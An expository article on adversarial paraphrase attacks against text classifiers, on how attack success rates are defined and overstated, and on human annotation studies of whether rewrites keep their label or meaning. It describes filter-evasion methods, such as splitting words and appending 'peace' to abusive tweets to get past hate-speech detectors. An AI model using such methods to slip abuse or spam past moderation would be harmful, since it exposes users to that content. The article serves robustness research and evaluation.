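# Human validation of adversarial paraphrases and the overstatement of attack success rates

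## What is a paraphrase attack, and how is its success counted?

A paraphrase attack rewords a text to make a text classifier give a wrong answer. A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, spam and legitimate emails, or truthful and deceptive statements. Researchers attack classifiers to measure their robustness, meaning how reliably they keep giving the right answer when someone says the same thing in other words. Robustness also matters in practice, because people who write spam or fake reviews have good reason to look for wording that gets past a filter.

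The idea comes from image recognition. Research in 2013 showed that a small, well-chosen change to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it, according to *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of TextAttack, a software library for such attacks. The page's example is a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after a change that the human eye cannot detect. The altered photograph clearly still shows a pig. With text, however, any change is visible, and changing one word can alter what a sentence means. Attacks on text therefore assume that the correct answer for the rewritten text is the same as for the original.

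Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, sort attacks by the size of the unit they alter. Character-level attacks add, delete or swap letters. Word-level attacks insert, delete or replace individual words, usually with synonyms. Paraphrase attacks, also called sentence-level or phrase-level attacks, rewrite all or much of a sentence, and researchers have explored them much less than the other two types. The rules for counting a success are the same for all three.

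### One sentence through an attack

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a collection of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The label that a dataset gives as correct is called the gold label. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) used one of these sentences, the negative remark "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", to attack a small neural network trained to recognise sentiment. The classifier that an attack tries to fool is called the victim model.

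The victim model first labelled the original sentence correctly. A second program, the generator, then produced rewrites, one of which was "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The victim model labelled this version incorrectly. Any reader would take the two sentences for the same complaint, so the true label is unchanged and the victim model made an error. In the strict sense, an adversarial example is a changed version of a correctly classified text that keeps its true label but that the victim model gets wrong, and this rewrite qualifies. Many papers use the term more loosely, for any output of an attack that changed the prediction, whether or not a person has looked at it.

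Attacks differ in how they test candidate rewrites. Iyyer and colleagues produced ten rewrites of each original and ran the victim model on them. Other attacks try one rewrite at a time and stop as soon as the prediction changes. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, against a classifier that labels personal stories as true or invented. The attackers were people and one language model. Each had up to ten attempts at each story and was shown the classifier's confidence after every attempt.

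*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into four components. A transformation produces candidate rewrites, a search method decides which to try next, a goal function tests whether the prediction has changed, and a set of constraints rules out candidates that differ too much from the original. The constraints are usually automatic filters, such as a program that scores how similar two sentences are. During the attack, they are the only safeguard against accepting a rewrite that changes the meaning.

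### Where the rewrites come from

Back-translation is the simplest source of paraphrases. A machine translation system translates an English sentence into another language and back, usually producing a somewhat different sentence. Iyyer and colleagues used Czech as the other language and took the ten most probable outputs. The paraphrases tend to keep the original grammar and change a few words. For example, in a review that praised an actor for using "his frailty", the word "frailty" became "weakness".

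A syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) changes the grammar instead. Iyyer and colleagues trained theirs on more than 50 million back-translated sentence pairs, after a parser had marked the grammatical structure of each sentence. The network takes a sentence and a template, which is a rough outline of the desired structure, and writes a paraphrase to fit. The template for the sentence about the suffering child called for a prepositional phrase, a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. When a sentence doesn't fit its template, the paraphrase can lose material. A review that began by calling a film "moody, heartbreaking" lost both adjectives. Even after Iyyer and colleagues used similarity scores to filter out the worst paraphrases, crowd workers gave the original label to only about three quarters of the successful ones in a sample.

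Language models are the newest generators, and researchers use them in two ways. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model that already wrote paraphrases. The reward grew as the victim model lost confidence in the correct label and fell to zero if the rewrite failed an automatic filter. Pfründer and colleagues instead prompted Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model, to make a true story look invented, or an invented one look true, while keeping the meaning, the grammar, a natural style and roughly the same length.

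The generators also differ in whether they use feedback from the victim model. Back-translation and SCPN, as Iyyer and colleagues used them, generate paraphrases without it. The two language-model attacks use the victim model's confidence to guide the rewriting, either during training or between attempts. This makes the search more effective, but it also rewards any change that shifts the prediction, including one that alters the sentence's meaning.

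### The attack success rate

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of correctly classified originals for which the attack finds a version that changes the victim model's prediction. Let x be an original text, y its gold label, f(x) the victim model's prediction and A(x) the rewrite that the attack returns. Then

**attack success rate = (number of originals with f(x) = y and f(A(x)) ≠ y) ÷ (number of originals with f(x) = y)**

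This is in substance the formula of Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark built from the output of many attacks.

TextAttack's documentation gives an example of a character-level attack on film reviews. The victim model misclassified 43 of the 200 reviews before any attack, so the library skipped those and attacked the other 157. The attack succeeded on 128 and failed on 29, for an attack success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%.

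The success rate excludes the 43 reviews because the attack did not cause the classifier's errors on them. Otherwise, a very poor classifier would make every attack look strong. The same rule applies outside text. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restricts the rate to correctly classified inputs to separate the effect of the attack from ordinary mistakes, and *SoundBreak* (2026) does the same for attacks that alter only the audio a model receives.

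Some papers don't follow this rule. The formula in *LimeAttack* (2023), a word-level attack, divides by the size of the whole dataset and counts every text whose final prediction is wrong. Taken literally, it would give (128 + 43)/200, or 85.5%, for TextAttack's example if the model's 43 original errors remain. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines the success rate as the fall in the victim model's accuracy, which in the example is 64 percentage points, from 78.5% to 14.5%. The same run therefore has a success rate of 64%, 81.5% or 85.5% depending on the definition, and none of these figures accounts for the quality of the rewrites.

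The rate also counts originals, not rewrites. Iyyer and colleagues call an original "broken" if the victim model labelled it correctly but got at least one of its paraphrases wrong. Roth and colleagues generated 48 candidates per original and likewise counted the attack as successful if at least one fooled the victim model and passed the filters. This is sensible because someone trying to get a message past a filter needs only one version that works. But the rate doesn't show how many candidates succeeded. In Roth and colleagues' film-review experiment, an average of 19.6 of the 48 did, and the score would have been the same if only one had. Generating more candidates also creates more chances for the one required success to be a rewrite that changed the meaning.

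These conventions are still used with newer victim models. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) attacked large language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and reported the share of attacks that deceived the victim model separately from semantic similarity.

### When the true label changes too

The formula compares the new prediction with y, the gold label of the *original*. Nobody has labelled the rewrite, so the attack carries the old label over. If the rewriting has changed the true label, the formula compares the prediction with the wrong answer.

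A paraphrase can change the true label, the victim model's prediction, both, or neither. The table of these four outcomes assumes a task with two labels and an original that the model classified correctly.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | Victim model is right; attack scores a failure | Victim model is wrong; attack scores a success |
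| **True label changes** | Victim model is wrong; attack scores a failure | Victim model is right; attack scores a success |

The sentence about the suffering child belongs at the top right. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls such cases fickle adversarial examples, because the model changes its output too easily. It calls the cases at the bottom left obstinate, because the correct answer has changed but the model's output has not. In one of its word-level examples, the task was to decide whether two questions had the same meaning. Both were about the difference between analog and digital systems. After the attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of them, the victim model still classified them as duplicates. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) had drawn the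 same distinction under the names sensitivity-based and invariance-based. The usual success rate leaves out obstinate errors, even though the model's answer is wrong.

The formula can count a correct prediction as a successful attack. Roth and colleagues list the kinds of rewrite that their model produced during training, using a negative review of the film *Safe Conduct* as the example. The review calls the film ambitious but says it "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". One rewrite drops the words "fails to", which makes the review positive. A victim model that labels this version positive is correct, but the formula still uses the original's negative gold label, so it counts the prediction as an error and the attack as a success.

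Automatic filters are meant to catch such cases but can miss them. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence described two bearded men sitting side by side, and the second said that two men were sitting down. A word-level attack changed the second sentence to describe women standing. The victim model correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, but the similarity filter still rated the altered sentence as close to the original. Morris argues that the flaw in such a case is in the filter, and that earlier research had attributed it to the victim model.

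With three or more labels, the bottom right corner is less clear-cut. If the true label changes from entailment to neutral while the prediction changes to contradiction, the victim model is wrong. This is still not the error reported for the attack, which is a change in the prediction when the true label stays the same.

### How people check the rewrites

The success rate adds the two right-hand cells together, and separating them requires a judgment about the rewritten text. An annotation study gets that judgment from people, often crowd workers hired online. Wang and colleagues had theirs practise on 20 ordinary examples and admitted only those who got at least 85% right. Small studies may rely on the researchers themselves. Roth and colleagues used three co-authors of the paper as annotators, who did not know which system had written which text.

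Annotators get different tasks depending on what the study measures. Iyyer and colleagues showed workers the rewritten text and asked them to choose its label, which the researchers then compared with the gold label. Roth and colleagues asked annotators whether the rewrite had the same sentiment as the original. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed people both versions and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They advise against the common practice of asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. Pfründer and colleagues showed raters a short summary of a story and one version of the story, and asked whether the version followed realistically from the summary. Some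 raters got the unaltered originals, which gave the researchers a baseline score.

Several people normally judge each text, so researchers need a rule for combining their answers. Roth and colleagues took a majority vote of three. Morris and colleagues averaged the ratings and proposed 4, "agree", as the lowest acceptable mean. Wang and colleagues collected five labels per text and kept a rewrite only if at least four annotators chose the original label. If only three of the five chose it, the rewrite would pass a simple majority vote but fail this rule.

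## Must a valid rewrite keep the label, the meaning, or both?

A rewrite is label-preserving if people would still give it the original's gold label, and meaning-preserving if people judge that it says the same thing as the original. An annotator who labels the rewrite and one who compares it with the original can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence. A label covers one aspect of a text, such as whether the reviewer liked the film, so label preservation depends on the classifier's task, while meaning preservation depends only on the two texts.

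Many attacks try to preserve the label by restricting changes of meaning. Morris and colleagues explain that the correct output normally stays the same as long as the meaning does. Even definitions can conflate the two conditions. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) sorts 25 uses of paraphrase into those that need an identical meaning and those that need only a similar one. It defines adversarial examples as label-preserving changes, but places them in the group that needs an identical meaning.

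### Strict and approximate paraphrase

Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, give a strict definition: two sentences are paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. They start from a view in the philosophy of language on which the meaning of a statement lies in its inferences, that is, in what follows from it and what it follows from. If x ⊨ x′ means that a reader can infer x′ from x, the condition is

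**x ⊨ x′ and x′ ⊨ x**

This test catches lost information. In one example, a news sentence reported that an evacuation went smoothly, "although passengers weren't told what was going on", and a participant's rewrite kept only the smooth evacuation. The rewrite follows from the original, but the pair fails because the rewrite doesn't imply that passengers were uninformed.

A language model, rather than a person, applied the test. Nighojkar and Licato paid crowd workers to write sentences that would pass it while looking as different as possible from the original, and the model accepted 3,232 of 5,007 attempts, or about 65%. This figure is a poor measure of how well people paraphrase, because the payment rewarded unusual wording and the total includes drafts. The model also made mistakes. It accepted "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!", and it rejected a rewrite that added the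 word "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale". The second mistake suggests a problem with the definition, because what follows from a sentence depends on what the reader already knows. In *Mutual Implication as a Measure of Textual Equivalence* (2021), Nighojkar and Licato recommend the test as a complement to other measures and discuss its limitations.

Linguists usually don't require paraphrases to entail each other. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) uses the term "quasi-paraphrase" for wording that conveys approximately the same meaning, and lists 25 kinds of change that produce it. Some of these, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, preserve the meaning almost exactly, but others alter it. "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube" count as quasi-paraphrases because the second describes a possible outcome of the first. Two reports of military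 deaths also count, though one gives "at least 23" and the other "about 25".

Ordinary judgments are fairly generous too. Bhagat and Hovy gave two annotators ten sentence pairs for nearly every kind of change. On average, the annotators accepted 70% of the pairs that replaced an action with its possible effect and 95% of those that replaced a number with an approximate one. Their agreement was 0.66 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Definitions still differ on tense. Bhagat and Hovy accept "Pat loved Chris" and "Pat loves Chris" as paraphrases, while *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) holds that past and future versions of a sentence typically are not.

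The definition affects any study that asks people whether a rewrite is "a good paraphrase", because annotators must apply their own standard. Under the looser standard, a rewrite can pass even if it turns a false claim into a true one.

### Where the label and the meaning come apart

The table gives four small changes and their effects. The last column shows that a change can be harmless in one task but invalidate the rewrite in another.

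| Change | Meaning | Sentiment label | Label in another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great service, and they finished a day early" becomes "Great service" | Changes | Stays positive | Changes, if the task is to find reviews that mention speed |
| "The best pizza in town" becomes "The worst pizza in town" | Reverses | Changes to negative | Stays, if the task is to sort reviews by type of business |
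| "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" becomes "…in 1942" | Changes | Stays neutral | Changes from true to false in fact-checking |
| "Why" becomes "wherefore" | Stays | Stays | Changes, if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English |

The "wherefore" case, from Morris and colleagues, is the only one of the four in which the rewrite keeps the meaning but not the label. This can happen when a task classifies the wording itself, but such tasks are uncommon. In most tasks the label depends on content, so a rewrite with exactly the same content keeps the label.

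Swapping "best" for "worst" leaves four of the five words in place, so a measure of word overlap would rate the two versions as close. Xu, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Elephant in the Room* (2020) that attacking text would be trivial if such swaps were allowed. An attack on a sentiment classifier could replace "amazing" with "awful", and an attack on a system asked for the year of an event could replace one number with another. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) uses the same kind of change to cause obstinate errors, in which the model's answer should change but doesn't.

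In sentiment classification, a rewrite can easily keep the label while changing the meaning. Reviews are labelled only positive or negative, so a rewrite of a positive restaurant review can drop a reason, change the dish or misreport the waiting time and still be positive. Annotators would accept all of these rewrites if they judged only the sentiment, but would reject them if the meaning had to stay the same.

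In fact-checking, keeping the label and keeping the meaning are nearly the same requirement, because almost any detail can decide the verdict. Some changes in meaning still preserve the label. A true claim can lose a detail and stay true, and a false claim can swap one wrong date for another and stay false. But removing a detail can also make a false claim true. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1942, carries trains" becomes true without the date. Studies that have language models rewrite claims for fact-checking therefore face a stricter requirement than studies of film reviews, even when both check only the label.

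Textual entailment has the same asymmetry, and strict logic shows exactly how far a rewrite can change the meaning while keeping each label. Let P be the first sentence and H the second.

- If P entails H, then P also entails anything that follows from H. A rewrite of "two men are sitting" as "people are sitting" loses information and keeps the label.
- If P contradicts H, then P also contradicts any sentence from which H follows. Here the rewrite may add information but can't safely lose it.
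- If the pair is neutral, neither direction is safe. A vaguer H may now follow from P, and a more specific one may contradict it.

One-way entailment in the right direction is enough to preserve an entailment or contradiction label, but only mutual entailment guarantees that a neutral label is preserved.

### Scoring label, meaning and naturalness separately

Because none of these properties guarantees the others, Xu and colleagues proposed scoring an attack on four criteria: whether it fools the victim model, and whether the rewrite resembles the original, reads naturally and keeps the original's label. They argue that programs can estimate the first three but that only people can judge the label.

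Xu and colleagues' human evaluation covered three word-level attacks on a small neural network that classified short Yelp reviews with 96.8% accuracy. TextFooler replaces the most influential words with synonyms until the prediction changes. HotFlip uses the model's internal calculations to find the replacement that most increases the model's error. TYC, named after its creators' initials, looks for replacements among words that the model represents by similar numbers. Xu and colleagues tuned the attacks to similar strengths so that no method could look better because its attack was weaker.

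The sample for each method and strength was 25 rewrites of positive reviews and 25 of negative ones. Crowd workers saw the original and the rewrite when judging whether the rewrite was a good paraphrase, but only the rewrite when rating how natural it was and choosing its sentiment. Other workers' answers about 50 unaltered reviews served as a baseline. The figures below are for the stronger setting, which reduced the victim model's accuracy to about 75%.

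| Text | Same sentiment as the original | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

People disagreed with the gold label or couldn't decide on about one in seven unaltered reviews. TextFooler's 31% is more than double that baseline. Workers also rated its rewrites as slightly more natural than the originals, so fluency did not guarantee an unchanged label. They found HotFlip's paraphrases poor, yet more than half kept their sentiment. With 50 texts per condition, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, too wide to rank TextFooler firmly above HotFlip on this question. Xu and colleagues concluded that all the methods sacrificed sentiment for attack strength and in a way "cheat" by reversing the review.

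The same team then tried to build an attack that would keep the label. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), a neural network learns to reproduce a review while lowering the victim model's confidence in the correct answer. Two annotators checked small samples as the design developed. In one early version, they recognised the original sentiment in 12% of the examples, saw the opposite sentiment in 8%, and couldn't tell in the remaining 80%. A rewrite that loses its original label thus often has no clear label, rather than the opposite one.

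Three changes increased the share of rewrites that kept the original sentiment. The first, label smoothing, trained the generator to make the victim model favor the wrong answer by about 60% to 40%, instead of with complete confidence. This weakened the incentive to insert strongly opposite words and raised the share to 46%. Adding word representations that keep opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" apart raised it to 64%. Finally, having the generator copy most of the review and rewrite only the most influential words raised it to 68%, with 2% of rewrites expressing the opposite sentiment.

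Xu and colleagues compared this final version of the generator with TextFooler and HotFlip by asking crowd workers the same three questions about 50 successful examples from each method. The workers rated TextFooler's rewrites closest to the originals and most natural, but the new generator kept the original sentiment best. The top-rated method therefore depended on whether workers were judging meaning or the label.

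A rewrite can keep its label even when it stops making sense. One complaint advised readers to "avoid" a business and warned of "plenty of headaches". The generator changed "avoid" to "canceling", which makes no sense there, but the review is still plainly negative. TextFooler changed "hard to deal with" to "tough to deal with", which keeps both the label and the meaning. Both changes are word replacements. Xu and colleagues had found that a ready-made paraphrase generator worked poorly on Yelp reviews. Their own generator writes whole sentences, but its copying step leaves most of the original in place. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about attacks that restructure a sentence.

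### Does the rewrite have to look ordinary?

Both evaluations count naturalness as part of quality, but researchers disagree about whether it should be. The usual argument for including it, given in the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), is that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so a practical attack has to escape notice and preserve both grammar and meaning. The survey makes an exception for examples used only to strengthen a model through training. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also requires that people not easily notice the change, and *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) investigated this concern with 378 readers.

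Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should not require changes to be imperceptible. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and still deliver the abuse, and gains nothing by hiding that the text was altered. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful content and needing few queries to the victim model above small changes and good writing. They attribute the confusion to researchers mixing security with other uses of adversarial text, such as evaluating models, explaining their decisions and producing training data. Of the eleven earlier attack papers in their survey, only three included fake news or hate speech among their tasks. Most used sentiment, entailment or news topics, which have no obvious attacker.

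Their notion of validity is close to label preservation, but it applies only to the harmful class. A rewritten abusive message must still be abusive, and a rewritten spam message must still be illegal or a waste of time, but neither has to keep the rest of the original's content.

Their case is strongest for hate speech. Chen and colleagues built a simple attack called ROCKET, which splits or misspells words and adds distracting ones. For abusive posts, the distractor was the word "peace", which the standard setting appended 180 times to tweets averaging 14 words. No reader would take the result for an ordinary tweet. Three annotators per example scored how much of the abusive content remained in 100 examples from each method, and ROCKET averaged 1.98 on a scale from 0 (none) to 2 (all).

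TextFooler averaged 0.87 on the same scale, and BERT-Attack, a word-level method that takes its replacements from a language model, averaged 0.35. Because each example received a whole-number score, an average of 0.35 means that at least 65 of the 100 examples scored 0, having lost all of the abuse. Yet BERT-Attack had a success rate of 56.8% on one of the two datasets behind that score. The usual measure here counts rewrites as successes even when they are no longer hate speech and so are no use to the person who wrote the original. ROCKET's odd appearance could still matter on platforms where human moderators review posts, which the experiment did not cover.

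Chen and colleagues ran the same check on fake reviews, where ROCKET scored 1.78 and BERT-Attack 0.45. These scores are harder to interpret because the label records whether a review is verified in one dataset and whether a computer wrote it in the other. Annotators can't tell either from the text, so they can judge whether a rewrite makes the same statements but not whether it keeps the label.

**Spam** is a mixed case. The recipient has to reply, pay or follow a link, and Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get a better response if they are fluent and look natural. Naturalness therefore matters because it helps persuade the recipient, not because the recipient might compare the message with an earlier draft. Requiring a rewrite to preserve the full meaning is too strict, since a spammer can replace the whole sales pitch as long as the offer and the way to accept it remain.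 The experiments cannot show how much unnatural wording recipients tolerate, because the annotators did not score spam and the attacks rarely worked on it. The highest success rates were 2.2% on one email collection and 6.5% on another.

In such cases, what a rewrite must preserve depends largely on its intended reader. Morris and colleagues mention people who download an illegally shared document. These readers know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and they don't mind unnatural wording so long as the content is intact. A plagiarised essay, in contrast, has to keep its meaning, get past the plagiarism checker and seem natural to the teacher.

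Producing a fluent rewrite no longer takes expertise, since Pfründer and colleagues' attack needed only a prompt to a general-purpose language model. This puts one part of Chen and colleagues' argument out of date. In 2022 they thought paraphrase attacks were unlikely in practice because an attacker would need a specialised paraphrasing model.

**A robustness benchmark** has no attacker and nobody to deceive, but it has the strictest label requirement. Every example must keep its gold label because the benchmark scores answers against it. Naturalness matters if the benchmark is meant to represent what users write, and much less if its purpose is to find any input on which the model fails. Whether the meaning must stay the same depends on what the researchers want to conclude. Suppose a rewrite drops a clause from a positive review, the review stays positive, and the victim model classifies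 it as negative. A benchmark of classification mistakes can count this as a real error. But the two texts no longer say the same thing, so the error is not evidence that the model fails when someone merely rewords a sentence. That conclusion requires a rewrite that preserves both the label and the meaning.

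## What did annotators find when they checked paraphrase generators?

Five papers from 2018 to 2022 include human checks of sentences that a program wrote to fool a model. The papers predate attacks that prompt a general-purpose language model, so the programs were translation systems and purpose-built networks. The victim models were small by current standards, which makes the success rates out of date, but the annotations still show how a rewriting program damages sentences, and how often.

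### Rating the paraphrases

Iyyer and colleagues first tested their generators without a victim model. One of these, SCPN, is a network that rewrites a sentence to fit a grammatical template. They took 100 sentence pairs from a held-out part of the back-translated corpus used to train it. Three crowd workers rated each pair 2 for a grammatical paraphrase, 1 for an ungrammatical paraphrase or 0 for no paraphrase.

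| Generator | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | No paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN with a template | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| SCPN with a full grammatical structure | 63.7% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Back-translation | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |

Iyyer and colleagues later used the template version in attacks. Its results were almost the same as back-translation's, so deliberately changing the grammar did not noticeably lower the quality.

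The percentages appear to be shares of the 300 individual ratings, since a single verdict on each of 100 pairs would give whole numbers. If so, 18.3% is 55 ratings. The number of sentences that failed can't be worked out from this figure, because one sentence could have received more than one zero.

The choice of sentences affected the result in two ways. An automatic filter had already removed rewrites that shared too few word sequences with the original or had a low similarity score, so the workers never saw the worst output. But Iyyer and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the grammatical outline had changed. Back-translation leaves it unchanged in 28.7% of cases, and those near-copies would probably have received good ratings.

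Iyyer and colleagues also tried a version of back-translation that searches for more varied wording. Workers judged that 49% of its outputs were not paraphrases, and the researchers did not use it in the attacks.

### How a paraphrase goes wrong

SCPN's mistakes follow from how it works. A template specifies only the top two levels of a sentence's grammatical structure. One network expands the template into a full structure, and a second writes a sentence to fit it. If the structure has no place for part of the original, the paraphrase tends to omit that part.

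**Lost clauses** are the clearest result. In one original, Damian encouraged the speaker, criticised, and always made them "go a little deeper". SCPN's version kept the encouragement but dropped the criticism. Another original said Grishanov thought Zacharias didn't deserve to die, and added that "he" saw the irony of his situation. The rewrite left out Grishanov, so the opinion became the narrator's and "he" seemed to mean Zacharias. Iyyer and colleagues attribute the first loss to a template with too little room and the second to a parser error.

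In a third original sentence, the speaker asked for water and promised to try to tell the listener something. Both versions of SCPN kept the request but dropped the promise, so neither rewrite has the same meaning as the original. Iyyer and colleagues correctly present this as a case in which the template version did as well as the full-structure version.

Unsuitable templates produce stranger results. A template for a different kind of sentence turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "look at the time the thief comes". A template for an exclamation turned a statement about Captain Picard helping the Borg to prepare into "oh, come on captain picard, the borg line for everything". Iyyer and colleagues mark both as failures. They do not mark "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?", although it turns a remark about the listener into a request. For the attacks,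 they drew ten templates at random from the twenty most common, so some were bound to suit a sentence badly.

**Wrong word senses** affect both generators. SCPN changed a remark about characters constructed "from figure to backstory" into "from memory to backstory". Back-translation turned "ruthlessness" into "recklessness". Both reviews kept their sentiment, so an annotator who checked only the label would accept them. The label may become wrong when the lost or altered words express the opinion, and Iyyer and colleagues mention missing negations as a particular concern.

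### Labelling the successful attacks

For their second check, Iyyer and colleagues used two tasks, sentiment on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and textual entailment on SICK, a collection of short, simple sentence pairs. They drew 100 random adversarial examples per generator for each task, and three workers labelled each example.

| Task | Generator | Held-out originals broken | Adversarial examples that kept the gold label |
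|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST) | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Sentiment (SST) | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Entailment (SICK) | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Entailment (SICK) | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Annotators disagreed with the gold label on between a fifth and a third of the apparent successes, depending on the task and generator. SCPN's paraphrases changed the classifier's prediction on about twice as many film reviews as back-translation's did, and they kept the gold label at least as often, which Iyyer and colleagues found encouraging. But with 100 examples per generator, a gap of about 12 points could arise by chance, so the results don't show that either generator preserved labels better.

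The first column shows percentages of originals and the second shows percentages of individual rewrites, so multiplying them gives a corrected success rate only under further assumptions.

Iyyer and colleagues don't say how they combined the three answers for each film review. Majority votes on 100 reviews would give a whole-number percentage, and 300 equally weighted answers could give 77.0% or 77.3%, but neither method could give the reported 77.1%. Some answers may have been missing or weighted differently. The workers also didn't label the original reviews, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with the gold labels on unaltered text.

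In the entailment task, the attack rewrote only the first sentence of each pair, so SCPN's tendency to drop clauses can make only two of the three labels wrong: entailment and contradiction. If the first sentence entails or contradicts the second, removing information from it can destroy that relationship. A neutral pair stays neutral, because a weaker first sentence can't entail or contradict anything that the stronger one did not. Iyyer and colleagues do not report the results for each label separately.

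*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) provides a comparison with unaltered texts, but for a different kind of attack, which adds a new sentence and leaves the original text alone. For restaurant and shop reviews, the program placed a slightly altered copy of one of the review's sentences at the front. One angry review mentioned "donkeys and chickens walking around". The added sentence had "chickens and chickens" instead, and the victim model's prediction moved from the most negative rating to the most positive.

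Crowd workers judged the sentiment of 100 reviews with and without the added sentence. Their majority vote was correct for about 95% of the originals and 82% of the attacked versions. The attack left every word of the original review in place, yet the 13-point drop is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. One version of the attack altered the whole sentence at once, and the other altered individual words. Workers preferred the first version's text in about 66% of 600 comparisons, but their accuracy was 82% for both.

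Wang and colleagues ran the same test on question answering, where the added sentence contained a false answer. People's scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 91.0 to 81.8 for the first version and 82.9 for the second. The researchers argue that much of this drop was noise, because they had settled tied votes at random. When they settled every tie in favour of the answer closest to the correct one, the second score rose from 82.9 to 89.2. But that rule can only raise scores, and they don't report the score for unaltered passages under the same rule.

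*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the lowest label-preservation rates. Their attack, StyleAdv, rewrites a sentence in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, tweets, poetry or song lyrics, and repeats this until the victim model's prediction changes or the attack has queried the model 50 times. They compared it with SCPN and an older method, here called GAN, that alters a numerical representation of the sentence and converts the result back into text.

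For each method, three annotators judged 200 adversarial examples made from SST sentences. They decided whether each example had the same sentiment as the original, and the majority verdict counted. The success rates below are for attacks on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification.

| Attack | Success rate against BERT | Kept the original sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| StyleAdv | 91.5% | 49.5% |
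| SCPN | 52.8% | 43% |
| GAN | 26.4% | 3% |

StyleAdv succeeded on more than 90% of the film reviews against all three victim models, but about half of the successful attacks sampled had lost the original sentiment. Qi and colleagues call this a common, unsolved problem in attack research.

Annotators had trouble recognizing the altered sentences. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues mixed 40 sentences rewritten in Bible style with 160 ordinary ones and asked three annotators to pick out the machine-altered text. The annotators scored 15 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many altered sentences they found with how often their picks were correct. The 40 sentences had not been selected for changing a model's prediction, so the result applies to the rewriting tool, not to successful attacks.

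### Judging the meaning

Two of the other papers examined whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, generated paraphrases by translating sentences into French and Portuguese and back. They attacked a sentiment classifier and a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures, using 100 originals that each model had answered correctly.

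They compared three ways of finding a rewrite. In the first, the program chose the candidate with the best similarity score. In the second, a person chose from the program's top five. In the third, a person wrote the rewrite, with ten attempts and immediate feedback on whether the prediction had changed. At least ten other workers then rated each result from 1, "completely unrelated", to 5, "exactly the same meaning", and a median of 4 or more counted as equivalent. The published counts, which cover 300 comparisons per task, give these totals:

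| Source of the rewrite | Sentiment | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Program's first choice | 26% | 36% |
| Person's choice from the program's top five | 33% | 45% |
| Written by a person | 25% | 34% |

Each figure is the share of all attempts that both changed the prediction and kept the meaning. The 74% that failed in the first row includes attempts that never fooled the model, so it is not the share of successful rewrites that were invalid. The improvement in the second row shows that the program had often found an acceptable rewrite but ranked a worse one above it.

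The program and the people did about equally well, but the rating question may have favoured the program. Its rewrites changed an average of 9.0 characters in the sentiment task and 6.2 in the picture task, compared with 43.3 and 18.1 for people. Its edits were often as small as turning "What is" into "What's". Morris and colleagues described a bias towards shared wording in similarity ratings, which benefits small edits.

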